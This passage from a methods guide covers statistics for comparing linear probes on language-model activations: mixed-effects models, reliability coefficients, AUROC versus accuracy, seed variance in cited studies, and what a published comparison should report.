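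Suppose the score is the probability a probe gives to the correct answer, and d is 0 for easy questions and 1 for hard ones. If the fit gives β = 0.85, β_d = −0.20, β_c = 0.01 and β_cd = 0.06 (invented numbers), probe A averages 0.85 on easy questions and 0.65 on hard ones, while probe B averages 0.86 and 0.72. B's advantage is almost entirely on hard questions. To test whether there is any difference between the probes, the experimenter refits the model without β_c and β_cd and compares the two fits with a likelihood-ratio test.

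The same kind of model divides the variance between questions and runs. Here are invented scores of one probe for three questions in three runs:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Question 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Question 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Without a term for difficulty, the estimated variance is 0.087 between questions, 0.007 between runs, and 0.010 for everything else. Hagmann and colleagues define a reliability coefficient as the share of the variance that lies between questions, here 0.087/0.103 = 84%. They cite a convention under which 75 to 90% is good.

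This coefficient can mislead for probes because it measures how consistently a probe separates hard questions from easy ones, not how precise its average score is. If a probe answers each question correctly in 75% of runs, there is no variance between questions and the coefficient is zero, even though accuracy on a large test set may be almost the same in every run.

The model above also assumes that, at a given difficulty, every question favours probe B by the same amount. If some questions consistently favour A and others B, the experimenter should add a random effect for each combination of question and probe. Otherwise, the model counts repeated runs on the same questions as new evidence and underestimates the standard error. If the same questions are in both tables, the same applies to training draws that consistently favour one probe. A logistic version of the model suits right-or-wrong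 results better.

### Accuracy, AUROC or a continuous score?

Accuracy discards information because a score just above the threshold counts the same as one far above it. The AUROC uses the ranking of the scores. A continuous measure, such as the gap between the average scores of true and false statements divided by the scores' standard deviation, also uses the distances between scores.

| True accuracy | Accuracy | AUROC | Standardised gap |
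|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100 | 68 | 66 |
| 95% | 100 | 78 | 53 |

*Test questions needed to detect the same small improvement, with accuracy set to 100. Calculated for normally distributed scores with equal spread in both classes.*

In this calculation, switching from accuracy to the AUROC reduces the number of questions needed by 22 to 32%. The saving can be larger in practice, since a badly placed threshold adds variance to accuracy but not to the AUROC. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is the wrong choice for a monitor that has to raise an alarm at a fixed one. The standardised gap is most useful near 100% accuracy, where there are few errors to count, but a few extreme scores can distort it. The average log loss can also be distorted, since a single confident mistake may dominate it.

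Reblitz-Richardson compared probes on three copies of a small language model, one trained on folk tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on texts by Darwin. The probes all had accuracies of 74 or 75%, but they differed on a continuous measure called "critical noise", the amount of random noise in the activations at which a probe's accuracy falls below 60%. Calculated from the probes' margins, the critical noise was 4.11 for the folk tales, 2.90 for the repeated statements and 4.63 for the Darwin texts.

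The paired difference between the first two was 1.34, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.47. Correcting for the smaller activations of the model trained on repeated statements reduced the difference by about two thirds, to 0.44 (0.01 to 0.91). Only one model was fine-tuned on each text, so the intervals also don't account for variation from repeating the fine-tuning.

### How recent studies use seeds

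In the same paper, Reblitz-Richardson used four seeds, each with its own split into training and test data, to test whether critical noise really declined between steps 7,000 and 30,000 of the language model's pretraining. The decline would count as real if the mean fell by at least 1.0 and by more than the standard deviation across seeds at either step. The mean fell by 2.19, from 4.65 to 2.46, and the larger standard deviation was 0.84, so the decline easily met both conditions.

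The second condition would be too lenient by itself. With four seeds and equal standard deviations, a decline just above the standard deviation is only about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two steps as independent. Since the same four seeds appear at both steps, it would be better to compare the decline with the spread of the four individual declines.

All four seeds also used unscaled noise. When Reblitz-Richardson scaled it to the size of the activations, the long decline in critical noise disappeared.

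*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) gives an example of a misleading single seed, though from an experiment without probes. Xu switched off attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, to find those that let a model continue a repeated pattern. As a control, Xu switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. On Pythia 1B, accuracy was normally 4.05% but rose to 36.05% in one control.

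Eight further random selections averaged 8.02%, ranging from 0.65% to 28.30%, so the original figure was the highest of nine. The average has a standard error of 2.9 points and is not clearly different from the normal accuracy. On another model, OLMo 1B, the original seed gave the median result of the nine, and the standard deviation across the eight new ones was only 0.40 points.

Xu recommends at least five seeds when an effect is large or has an unexpected sign, and considers one seed adequate when the effect is small and in the expected direction. Five is a low minimum, because with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, as on Pythia 1B, the mean of five seeds still has a standard error of 3.7 points. Repeating only the surprising results introduces a bias, because a lucky result that fits expectations never gets a second run. Extra runs of linear probes on stored activations take so little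 compute that there is rarely a reason to use fewer seeds for small effects in the expected direction.

### What to report

The table lists what a published comparison should state, with invented numbers as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Sources varied | Training and test draw, the same for both probes |
| Held fixed | Language model, prompt, layer, penalty |
| Number of runs | 20 |
| Draw sizes | 400 training and 200 test questions from a pool of 600 |
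| Average overlap between two runs | 267 training and 67 test questions |
| Mean difference in accuracy | 2.0 points |
| Spread of the differences | 3.0 points |
| Standard error if the runs were independent | 0.7 points |
| Standard error after the Nadeau–Bengio correction | 2.2 points |
| Difference by difficulty level | 1.0 points on the easy half, 3.0 on the hard half |

The uncorrected standard error gives a 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.4 points, which seems to show that one probe is better. The corrected interval is −2.7 to 6.7 points, which includes zero. The experiment has more than the 18 runs the power formula requires, but its runs are not independent. A reader could not detect this problem from the number of runs and the spread alone.

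The results for each difficulty level also need their own standard errors and numbers of questions. With about 100 test questions per level in each run, a difference of 1.0 points at one level and 3.0 at the other may be due to chance. It also helps to state how many layers, probe types and penalties the experimenter tried. Publishing the result for every question in every run would let others calculate q, fit a mixed-effects model or use a different measure of difficulty without repeating the experiment.
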